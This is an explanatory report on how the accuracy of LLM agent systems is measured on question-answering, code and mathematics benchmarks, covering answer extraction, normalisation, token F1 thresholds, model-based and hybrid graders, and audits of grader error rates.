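# How the accuracy of LLM agent systems is measured on question answering, code and mathematics

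## What an accuracy figure for an agent system contains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent system is one or more LLMs together with the prompts, tools and control code that carry a task through to a final output, such as a number, a name or a piece of software. Researchers measure agent systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers or with tests that an answer must pass, and they usually report one accuracy figure per benchmark. That figure depends on the system, but also on how the researchers read the answers, which tasks they picked, how many times they ran them and what they compared the result with.

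The scaffold is the code around the model that supplies prompts and tools and decides when to stop. A single-agent system has one controlling thread of model calls. One example is BenchAgent Core, from *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 takes up to 15 steps on a task, can run Python as it works, and then submits an answer. In a multi-agent system, some model calls take other agents' output as input. The standard example is debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

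Whether a system counts as single-agent or multi-agent often depends on how it is labelled. BenchAgent Core can pass a web search to a helper that takes up to ten steps of its own, but Fu and colleagues count the system as one agent because they treat the helper as a shared tool. *FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists self-consistency (drawing several independent answers from one model and taking the most frequent) as a single-agent method. It lists LLM-Majority as a multi-agent system, although it describes that method as a majority vote over independent answers too, and agents don't read each other's work in either method.

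### One task, from output to score

One problem in GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, concerns a Mrs. Lim, who has 200 gallons of milk, keeps 24 and sells the rest at $3.50 a gallon. How much does she earn? The reference answer is 616. Suppose an agent system finishes with the sentence "Mrs. Lim earned $616.00 from 176 gallons." That is right, but whether it scores depends on the grader, meaning whatever turns a final output into correct or incorrect. (Many papers call this a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues used that word for a trained model that ranks candidate answers before the system submits one.)

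The grader first has to extract an answer from the sentence. If its rule is to take the last number in the text, it extracts 176 and marks the system wrong. If it looks for a prescribed answer line, it finds nothing, since the system did not write one. If it does extract "$616.00", it normalises the string by stripping the dollar sign and perhaps the zeros, then compares the result with the reference. Exact match requires the two strings to be identical after normalisation, so "616.00" fails if the zeros are still there. Fu and colleagues instead compare GSM8K answers as numbers and accept anything within a millionth of the reference. The grader then records a 1 or a 0. The evaluation also needs a rule for systems that crash or return nothing readable. Fu and colleagues score these cases 0 and keep the tasks in the denominator. Dropping them would raise the accuracy.

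The grader checks code by running a test suite instead of comparing it with a reference answer, and the program scores 1 only if it passes every test. Short written answers usually get partial credit through token F1, the harmonic mean of word-overlap precision and recall. If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the system writes "President Barack Obama", two of its three words match and both reference words are present, so F1 is 0.8, while exact match would give 0. Most papers average these F1 scores over the questions. Fu and colleagues instead count any F1 of 0.3 or more as 1, so their percentages on such questions measure something different from an average F1.

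All of these are rule-based graders, which apply fixed rules for strings, numbers and algebra. A model-based grader is a language model asked whether an answer matches the reference. Both kinds can mark a correct answer wrong (a false negative) or a wrong answer correct (a false positive). A grader's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. If 80 of 100 outputs are correct and a grader accepts 76 of those 80 plus 2 wrong ones, its precision is 97% (76/78) and its recall is 95% (76/80). The published accuracy is then 78%, two points below the true accuracy.

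### From scores to a difference

An attempt is one try at one task, and a run is one pass over the whole benchmark. The usual figure, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a system has an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass@3 is 99% and its pass^3 is 51%.

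In three runs by Fu and colleagues on the same 400 GSM8K problems, BenchAgent Core, a single agent, solved 378, 380 and 372. Its mean accuracy is 94.17%, and its run-to-run spread, the standard deviation of scores when the same system repeats the same tasks, is 1.04 points. Their debate system solved 374, 382 and 365, a mean of 93.42%. The single agent's lead is 0.75 points, or nine more solved problems in 1,200 attempts, and debate was ahead in the second run. More runs would make both means more precise but would not reduce task-sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on these 400 problems rather than others of the same kind.

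Many papers combine several benchmarks into one number. Fu and colleagues pool the tasks from all benchmarks, so larger benchmarks count for more. Other papers average the benchmark scores, so a set of 131 programming problems counts as much as a set of 1,055 word problems.

Measuring a difference in accuracy also requires a second system for comparison. The weakest baseline for a multi-agent system is a single-pass baseline, in which one model answers once. A sampled baseline takes a vote over several independent answers. A matched-budget baseline is a single-agent system given the same amount of a declared resource as the multi-agent system, such as the same number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). In the GSM8K comparison above, each execution had the same step limits, but the debate system used 2.8 times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored slightly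 lower.

### The benchmarks

Nine benchmarks account for most of the figures in this literature.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from school competitions, with difficulty ratings from 1 to 5, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The standard split, as *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) gives it, is 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.
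- AIME is an American mathematics competition. The 2025 edition has 30 problems in two papers.
- HumanEval has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).
- MBPP has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, checked and edited 426 of them by hand.
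- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The test answers are not public, as *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) notes, so researchers often use the 7,405 development questions.
- DROP, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), has 96,000 questions about a paragraph that call for counting, sorting or adding.
- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions for an assistant that can browse, open files and use tools. Most published results use the 165 questions of its public validation set.
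- SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced, has 500 reported faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The system edits the project's code, and the grader runs unit tests on the result.

On the last two, the scaffold affects the score so much that the result can hardly be attributed to the model alone. SWE-bench's full leaderboard lists simple loops around one model alongside systems that make many attempts and review them. Scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rose significantly in February 2026 after the institute upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and reran key models.

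### The AFlow convention

Many later multi-agent papers reuse the test set-up and reporting of *AFlow* (2024). In *AFlow*, one language model searches for a good workflow (a scripted arrangement of model calls) and another carries it out. The paper uses six benchmarks, the nine above without AIME, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified. It uses one fifth of each for the search and four fifths for the final score. It takes 1,000 random questions each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 617 problems of the highest difficulty from four of the seven subjects in MATH, leaving out algebra, intermediate algebra and geometry. It reports solve rate for mathematics (the share of problems with the right final answer), pass@1 for code and F1 for question answering, each averaged over three tests. The main comparison uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024.

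*AFlow* says it uses the "full datasets" for the other three benchmarks, but for GSM8K and MBPP these appear to be subsets. Wang and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, list 264 and 1,055 GSM8K problems for the two parts. These total 1,319, roughly the original test set, while all of GSM8K has about 8,500 problems. Their MBPP parts total 427, about the number that Austin and colleagues checked by hand, and Fu and colleagues label AFlow's file the "sanitized" MBPP. The HumanEval test part has 131 problems, so each is worth 0.76 percentage points. *AFlow* reports 94.7% there and 91.6% for self-consistency, a difference of four problems.

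Researchers still use this convention two years later. Wang and colleagues apply it to GPT-4o-mini, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the newer Gemma-4-26B, with five runs instead of three and their own selection of 605 MATH problems. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCo-Op*, use the six benchmarks and the same metrics with GPT-4o-mini. *HierFlow* (2026) omits DROP and keeps the rest. *Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026), from October, uses AFlow's splits and three test executions, also with GPT-4o-mini for the main results.

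Some of the numbers are as old as the protocol. Seven baseline methods appear in the tables of *AFlow*, Shen and colleagues and *Fusion is the New Mutation*, and all 42 of their benchmark scores agree to the decimal. Fresh runs would hardly do that, so the later papers almost certainly copied the 2024 values and set new systems beside them. Where researchers did run things again, the scores moved. A single call to GPT-4o-mini solves 92.7% of GSM8K in the 2024 table and 86.3% in the runs of Wang and colleagues. AFlow itself came out lower on every benchmark in both reruns, with GPT-4o-mini carrying out the workflows each time:

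| Benchmark | *AFlow* | Rerun by Shen and colleagues | Rerun by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 73.5 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| DROP | 80.6 | 68.9 | 79.7 |
| HumanEval | 94.7 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| MBPP | 83.4 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.5 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
| MATH | 56.2 | 53.1 | 50.5 |

The original figures may still be right, because the later tests used different setups. *AFlow* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, to write the workflows, while Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write them as well as run them. Wang and colleagues used a different set of MATH problems and slightly more random sampling. The rerun by Shen and colleagues is also questionable in places, since their cost table gives AFlow 72.4 on MBPP and 20.0 on HotpotQA. Still, gaps of three to six points are larger than many of the improvements that papers in this area report. *Fusion is the New Mutation*,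 for example, beats AFlow's 2024 figures by 1.4 points on average.

### How much room is left

Testing with small or old models makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. Wang and colleagues used Gemma-4-26B, which is far from the strongest model available. One plain call to it scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 90.8% on HumanEval, and their multi-agent system reached 95.6% and 94.8%. Leading models should do at least as well. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, so only a few points are left to gain. On DROP, the same multi-agent system reached an F1 of 92.0, while human experts scored 96.4 in tests by Dua and colleagues.

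A stronger model can also shrink a new method's measured gain. In *Fusion is the New Mutation*, the new method leads AFlow on MATH by 1.9 points with GPT-4o-mini, 58.1 to 56.2. With Gemini-3-Flash, both score about 87 and AFlow is ahead by 0.2 points. On HotpotQA, however, the new method's lead barely changes, from 2.4 points to 2.2.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified approached the maximum within months. The best score was 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* objected that many of the tests reject correct solutions. By June, Claude Fable 5 had averaged 95% over five trials, according to Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty and now marks the benchmark "Flawed". According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, developers are moving to SWE-bench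 Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Claude Fable 5 already solves 80% of it.

The GAIA and AIME figures in agent papers reflect the age of the models tested. On GAIA, Mialon and colleagues measured 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins in 2023. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025 and has since had several successors. The single agent of Fu and colleagues solved 49% of AIME 2025 and 38% of GAIA, but it ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so neither figure shows what current systems can do.

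## How written and mathematical answers are matched to a reference

Rule-based grading extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference. Extraction can change a score more than the other two steps, even though it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Extracting the answer

Extraction is easiest when the system gives its answer separately from its reasoning. Fu and colleagues require every system to call a function named final_answer with a concise answer, so the grader receives little more than a short string. Most evaluations instead require the system to put its answer on a marked line, which they find with a text pattern. For example, the prompt on GAIA's leaderboard instructs the system to write "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by the answer.

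Models trained on mathematics often put the answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. The grader should take the last box in the text, because earlier boxes may hold intermediate results. The evaluation code of AISBench, a benchmarking toolkit, does this. The grader also has to count braces, because a pattern that stops at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. If the grader finds no marker, it can fall back on the last number in the text, which in the milk problem was the number of gallons.

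Math-Verify, an open-source grader from Hugging Face, combines several of these methods. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify* page, the program searches the text for a list of answer patterns, from the most specific format to the most general. For each pattern, it starts with the match nearest the end of the text, and it returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression.

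*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much answer extraction can affect measured accuracy. It graded the same 4,000 outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 MATH problems in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model's earlier training had used boxes for final answers. A grader that looked only for the "Answer:" line gave an accuracy of 18.55%. Accepting boxed answers as well raised it to 78.15%, and replacing string comparison with Math-Verify raised it to 96.35%.

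Training the model to reason more briefly also made its formatting plainer. After this training, accuracy rose by 66 points when measured with the first grader but fell by 3 points with Math-Verify. That drop was largely an extraction problem. Some of the new outputs gave the answer only on a plain "Answer:" line, and Math-Verify's default settings cannot extract a word such as "Evelyn" from one. A second pass over those lines recovered 3.2 points. Formatting could similarly distort a comparison between a single agent and a multi-agent system whose last agent rewrites the answer in its own format.

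Rule-based grading can also find a correct answer and still mark it wrong because its wording differs from the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from the failure to find an answer at all, using 36 models that were asked to end with "Final answer:". Rule-based grading understated Llama-3 70B's accuracy on mathematics by 30 points, almost entirely because the pattern used to extract answers found none. It understated Gemma-3 27B's accuracy on reading questions by 29 points because the answers were wordier than the references, even though the pattern found nearly every answer.

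### Normalisation and exact match

The usual rules for short written answers come from SQuAD, an older reading-comprehension benchmark. Its official script, in the copy that Hugging Face hosts, normalises both the answer and the reference in this order:

1. Convert all letters to lower case.
2. Delete every punctuation character.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space and trim the ends.

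Under these rules, "The Eiffel Tower." is an exact match for "Eiffel tower". If a question has several references, the script keeps the best score among them. A missing answer scores 0, and the published figure is the mean over all questions.

These rules work well for names but can produce wrong results for numbers. Deleting punctuation also deletes decimal points and minus signs, so "3.5" matches "35" and "-5" matches "5", while "616.00" becomes "61600" and fails to match "616". The script also deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "20th-century" becomes a single word that does not match "20th century". It removes any standalone "a" as an article, so "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin".

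### Token F1

To compute token F1, let p be the number of words in the normalised answer, r the number in the normalised reference, and m the number that they share. A repeated word counts as often as it occurs in both. Then:

- precision = m / p
- recall = m / r
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (p + r)

If a system answers "University of California Berkeley" and the reference is "University of California Los Angeles", the answer has four words, the reference has five, and they share three. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 6/9, or 0.67, even though the answer names the wrong university. The correct answer "UCLA" would score 0 because it shares no word with the reference.

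The formula also ignores word order. "Boston beat Chicago" and "Chicago beat Boston" have an F1 of 1, although exact match would count them as different. Averaging F1 over many questions cancels some of these errors. But if an answer counts as correct only when its F1 reaches a threshold, an error that moves it across the threshold changes its score by a full point.

### What a threshold does

The Berkeley answer scores well above the 0.3 threshold that Fu and colleagues apply to HotpotQA and DROP. This threshold is lenient towards wrong answers that share words with the reference, but it can reject correct answers that contain extra words. If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, F1 is 2/(p + 1), where p is the number of words in the answer, excluding articles. The answer therefore passes with up to five words and fails with six or more. For the reference "Paris", "Paris,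 the capital of France" scores 0.40 and passes, while "It is Paris, the capital of France" scores 0.29 and fails.

Their criteria for all ten benchmarks are below, each with a made-up example of an answer it would misjudge. Three of the benchmarks have not come up before. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions, and IFEval has prompts with checkable instructions such as a word limit.

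| Benchmark | What counts as correct | A misjudged answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Extracted number within 10⁻⁶ of the reference | "616 gallons" passes when the answer is $616 |
| MATH, AIME | String match, symbolic equivalence, or numeric agreement within an absolute 10⁻³ | On MATH, 0 passes when the reference is 1/2000 |
| DROP | Token F1 of at least 0.3, taking the best pair if a vertical bar divides the answer or reference into segments | Two guesses with a bar between them pass if either is right |
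| HotpotQA | Token F1 of at least 0.3 | "University of California Berkeley" passes for Los Angeles |
| BBH | The benchmark's official matching, with sequences in the required order | The text of the right option can fail if the reference is its letter |
| MMLU-Pro | Extracted option matches the reference option | A lucky guess passes |
| HumanEval | All supplied tests pass, with a limit of 60 seconds | A program passes if it fails only on inputs that the tests omit |
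| MBPP | All supplied tests pass, with a limit of 15 seconds | A correct program that needs 20 seconds fails |
| IFEval | The response satisfies every instruction in the prompt | Nonsense of the required length passes |

Thresholded F1 measures the share of questions whose F1 reaches a set threshold, while mean F1 measures the average overlap with the reference. Suppose one system adds extra words to every answer and gets an F1 of 0.35 on all 100 questions. Its mean F1 is 35%, but its thresholded accuracy is 100% if the threshold is 0.35 or lower. A second system matches 60 references perfectly and has no overlap with the other 40, so it scores 60% on both measures. The first system is 40 points ahead on thresholded accuracy and 25 points behind on mean F1.

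The two figures also can't be converted into each other. If a share s of the answers reaches the threshold of 0.3, the mean F1 can be at most s + 0.3(1 − s), because the passing answers score at most 1 and the rest score below 0.3. *AFlow*'s mean F1 of 73.5 on HotpotQA therefore implies a thresholded accuracy anywhere from 62% to 100%. Readers can't tell which system is better by comparing that 73.5 with a percentage from Fu and colleagues.

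Mean F1 can also hide differences that a model-based grader detects. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for an agent system that stores and reuses past attempts. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search questions, Memento and a simpler retrieval baseline both have a mean F1 of 42.0, but their model-based scores are 74.6 and 59.6 respectively. The baseline's figures come from an earlier paper whose grading prompt Zhou and colleagues reused, so the two systems were not evaluated side by side, but a 15-point gap between systems with identical F1 scores is hard to attribute to that alone.

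### GAIA's near-exact match

The official GAIA scorer, whose code is also on Hugging Face, chooses its rule by looking at the reference.

- If the reference is a number, the scorer deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer and converts the rest to a number. The two must be exactly equal. "$1,000" matches 1000, but "17 km" does not match 17, because the conversion fails.
- If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. It splits both strings at those characters and requires the same number of items in the same order. Each number in the list follows the number rule. For other items the scorer ignores case and spaces but keeps punctuation.
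- For any other reference, the scorer deletes all spaces and punctuation, converts to lower case and requires identical strings. "Sea gull" matches "seagull".

Unlike the SQuAD script, GAIA's official scorer keeps articles, so "The Beatles" does not match "Beatles". Zhou and colleagues, however, say its normalisation removes articles. If they scored their validation runs that way, they accepted some answers that the leaderboard would reject.

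Rules this strict work only if the prompt tells the system how to format its answer. GAIA's prompt asks for as few words as possible, with no articles or abbreviations in strings and no commas or units in numbers. A scaffold that omits those instructions will lose points on correct answers. Fu and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-4o-mini judge each GAIA answer and then reviewing the verdicts by hand. Their GAIA percentages allow for differences in wording that would lose points on the official leaderboard.

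### Numeric tolerance and symbolic comparison

An absolute tolerance allows the same margin whatever the size of the number. With a margin of 10⁻³, an answer of 0 is accepted when the reference is 1/2000, although it is off by 100%. If the reference is 1000√2, about 1414.2136, the answer 1414.21 is rejected despite being right to six digits. A relative tolerance of one part in 100,000 would reject the first answer and accept the second. On AIME the choice makes no difference, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

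Symbolic comparison can match answers that are equal but written differently, such as √8 and 2√2. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) convert the answer and the reference into expressions in SymPy, an open-source algebra library for Python. Their grader subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference and accepts the answer if the result is 0. If an answer has several components, the grader compares them one by one.

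Math-Verify runs faster checks first. It compares the normalised strings, then looks for the same structure in a different order (a + b and b + a), then tests whether numbers are equal within a set precision. It also checks whether the difference between the two answers simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals and matrices have their own rules. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists pairs that an older grader rejected, including 1/3 with 0.333333, "k = 1" with "1", and {1} ∪ {1,4} with {1,4}. Switching to Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 points.

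A check for algebraic equality sometimes accepts an answer that doesn't solve the problem. If a problem asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, the reference is (x − 1)². A system that answers x² − 2x + 1 has only copied the question, but its answer passes because the difference between the two expressions is zero. Math-Verify has a safeguard against this for inequalities. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the answer 1 < x < 2 fails by default if the reference is the interval (1, 2), since a system could have copied the inequality from the problem. The answer (1, 2) passes if the reference is the inequality. Swapping the two arguments can therefore change the verdict, so an implementer has to put the reference first and the answer second.

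Small details of the software also affect measured accuracy. GAIA's scorer turns "50%" into 50, whereas Math-Verify turns it into 0.5. A reward function in TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares them as plain strings. Two laboratories could therefore run the same code on the same outputs and get different accuracies if only one of them has Math-Verify installed.

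### Asking a model

A model-based grader follows a prompt instead of these rules. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (Li, Saparina and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to grade HotpotQA answers with GPT-5-mini. The grader receives the question, a list of accepted answers and the system's answer, and must reply "correct" or "incorrect". Eight worked examples in the prompt show how to distinguish the two.

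Token F1 gives different results on those examples. One question asks who wrote a 2002 edition of *The Taming of the Shrew*, and the accepted answers are "William Shakespeare" and "Roma Gill". The prompt labels "W Shakespeare" correct and "Roma Shakespeare" incorrect, yet both have an F1 of 0.5. In another example, "20th century." is labeled correct for the reference "20th-century philosophy", but its F1 is 0 because the hyphen makes "20th-century" a single token.

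The examples in the grading prompt also determine how lenient the grader is. In one example, the question asks for Song Kang-ho's job in the film *Parasite*, and the reference is "actor". The graded answer says which character he plays, and the prompt labels it correct. A stricter researcher could reasonably have labelled it incorrect because it never names a job. A score from a model-based grader is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the grading model and the full prompt.

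The grading model can be small. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a classifier with 210 million parameters on about a million combinations of question, answer and reference. It scores each answer between 0 and 1 and accepts those above 0.5. The training labels came from a larger model, so the classifier may well reproduce that model's mistakes.

### Hybrid graders

A hybrid grader applies rules first and asks a model only about the answers that the rules reject. In Snopov and Magai's version, SymPy first accepts the answers it can match to the reference. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then judge each remaining answer independently, and the majority decides. The researchers checked 30% of these cases by hand and used their own verdicts for those. All three judges were also among the systems being tested, but a model's vote for its own answer could not decide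 a case on its own.

This arrangement saves model calls because the model checks only the answers that the rules rejected. It can accept a correct answer among these, but it cannot correct the error when the rules accept a wrong answer, such as the copied polynomial above. It may also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected. Without the manual check, the accuracy measured by a hybrid can only be equal to or higher than that measured by its rules alone.

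### One answer under every method

Suppose the reference answer to the milk problem is 616 and the grader has extracted "616 dollars" from a system's response, which is correct. The results below follow from each method's rules, except for the model's verdict, which is the expected one. The hybrid method applies the benchmark's own rules first and uses a model as the fallback, as OpenJarvis, an open-source agent project, does for GAIA.

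| Method | How it treats "616 dollars" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (SQuAD rules) | "616 dollars" and "616" differ | Wrong |
| Token F1 | One shared word, 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| F1 of at least 0.3 | 0.67 is above the threshold | Correct |
| GAIA scorer | "616 dollars" does not convert to a number | Wrong |
| Number within 10⁻⁶ | Extracts 616, difference 0 | Correct |
| Math-Verify | Extracts 616 without the unit, difference 0 | Correct |
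| Model-based grader | Same amount, with a unit | Correct |
| Hybrid (GAIA rules, then a model) | The rules reject it and the model accepts it | Correct |

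## Audits of graders against labelled answers

Researchers audit a grader to measure how often it is wrong. They collect answers from models, have people or a strong language model label each one as correct or incorrect, run the grader on the same answers and count its errors.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports all four counts from such an audit. The benchmark contains questions about long recordings of agents at work, and the model Qwen3-32B grades the answers. For the audit, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2.

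| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 190 | 7 |
| Grader rejects | 15 | 88 |

The grader's precision is 190/197, or 96.4%, and its recall is 190/205, or 92.7%. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 7/95, or 7.4%.

High precision does not guarantee a low false-positive rate, because precision also depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a grader accepts 792 of those and 8 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision is 99% (792 of 800 accepted answers), but its false-positive rate is 8%.

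### Rule-based graders on mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two answers to each question from four open models, for a total of 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference. To check those labels, two people marked 1,000 examples, 200 from each of the four datasets and 200 from a general-science collection. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.93.

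The researchers then tested three rule-based graders on the answers of the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives the recall of each.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

On mathematics, precision was at least 99% in every case, so nearly all the errors were correct answers marked wrong. Recall averaged 86% for VERL, which mostly compares strings, and 92% and 93% for Qwen-Math and Math-Verify, which can parse formulas. The average recall of 86% given in the paper's introduction is for VERL alone.

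One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4. Another wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for choosing 4 items from n. Answers like these are more common on hard questions, which may be why recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1. Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from the two models that write long reasoning, and a larger share from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve.

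This pattern can shrink a better system's measured lead. Suppose one system solves 70 of 100 tasks, and another solves the same 70 plus ten harder ones. If the grader accepts 95% of correct answers to the 70 and 78% of correct answers to the harder ten, the measured lead is 7.8 points instead of 10.

### Rewrites that are correct by construction

An audit can avoid labels by starting from reference answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) changed the form of reference answers but not their value, for example by adding a full stop, and submitted the altered answers to four grader configurations. Any rejection of these answers must be an error. The test also included changes that made the answer wrong. In total, it used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and 43 kinds of change, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

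| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic references |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade of string, number and SymPy checks | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

LaTeX is the notation researchers use to typeset formulas. The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than difficult algebra, caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer it processed, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent pairs.

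These percentages do not estimate recall on a benchmark, because models do not produce all these variants equally often, and Xin makes no claim about the effect on any model's score. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, which used real model outputs, Math-Verify accepted 93% of correct answers. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the overall rates cover different sets of pairs, ranging in size from 22,953 to 31,266. Removing the synthetic references narrows the range of rates from 41 percentage points to 31 and swaps the top two configurations. Even so, the settings matter enough that a paper should state them, and Xin recommends reporting the grader's name, version, extraction settings and runtime.

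The same audit found that the cascade produces false positives on large numbers because it accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. For example, a system that answers $12,001 to a word problem gets full credit when the correct answer is $12,000.

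### Counting correct answers among the rejections

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only answers that a grader had rejected. A small DeepSeek model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. The rule-based Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that contained a boxed result. Two language models rechecked these answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the answer or reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

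The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the grader rejected, is much lower. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total. If most of the 774,000 answers that the grader accepted were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of all correct answers.

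The share of rejections that are mistaken rises with the system's accuracy, even if the grader stays the same. For example, a grader might accept 90% of correct answers and reject every wrong one. If a system answers 50 of 100 tasks correctly, the grader rejects 55 answers, of which 5 are correct (9%). If the system answers 90 correctly, the grader rejects 19 answers, of which 9 are correct (47%).

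In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the general-science collection in the table above from web pages on physics, chemistry, finance and other fields, and trained a small model to grade short answers. On 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, their model agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, and a rule-based grader built on Math-Verify agreed 22.2% of the time. For example, the Math-Verify grader rejected "4.9 N·m" where the reference was "4.9 J", although a newton-metre of work is a joule.

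That comparison favours the trained model in two ways. The model was trained on Gemini's verdicts, so it had learned to agree with them. The sample also contained no answers that Gemini had labelled wrong, so a grader that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 47% for Math-Verify on the same collection, with different answers, labelled by GPT-4o. Math-Verify's recall therefore varies with the test, from 22.2% to 47% here, but both results show that rules made for mathematics miss most correct answers in other fields.

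### Model-based graders

Huang and colleagues also tested the grader from Ma and colleagues on their mathematics answers. Used alone, it accepted 97% of the correct answers on average. When it was used as a fallback after Math-Verify, recall and precision were both 99%. But a model does not always improve on rules. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used alone, accepted only 76% of correct answers, which the researchers attribute to small models overthinking some easy cases.

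Other studies found much higher error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one that used MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some model-based graders accept empty or irrelevant answers.

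Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based graders lean towards accepting answers, though they note exceptions. One is the grader in *AMA-Bench*, which rejected 7.3% of correct answers and accepted 7.4% of wrong ones. The false-positive rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%, because the sample had only 95 wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues also ran four other models as graders on the same 300 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the main grader on 92.8% of the answers and DeepSeek-v3.2 on 84.7%.

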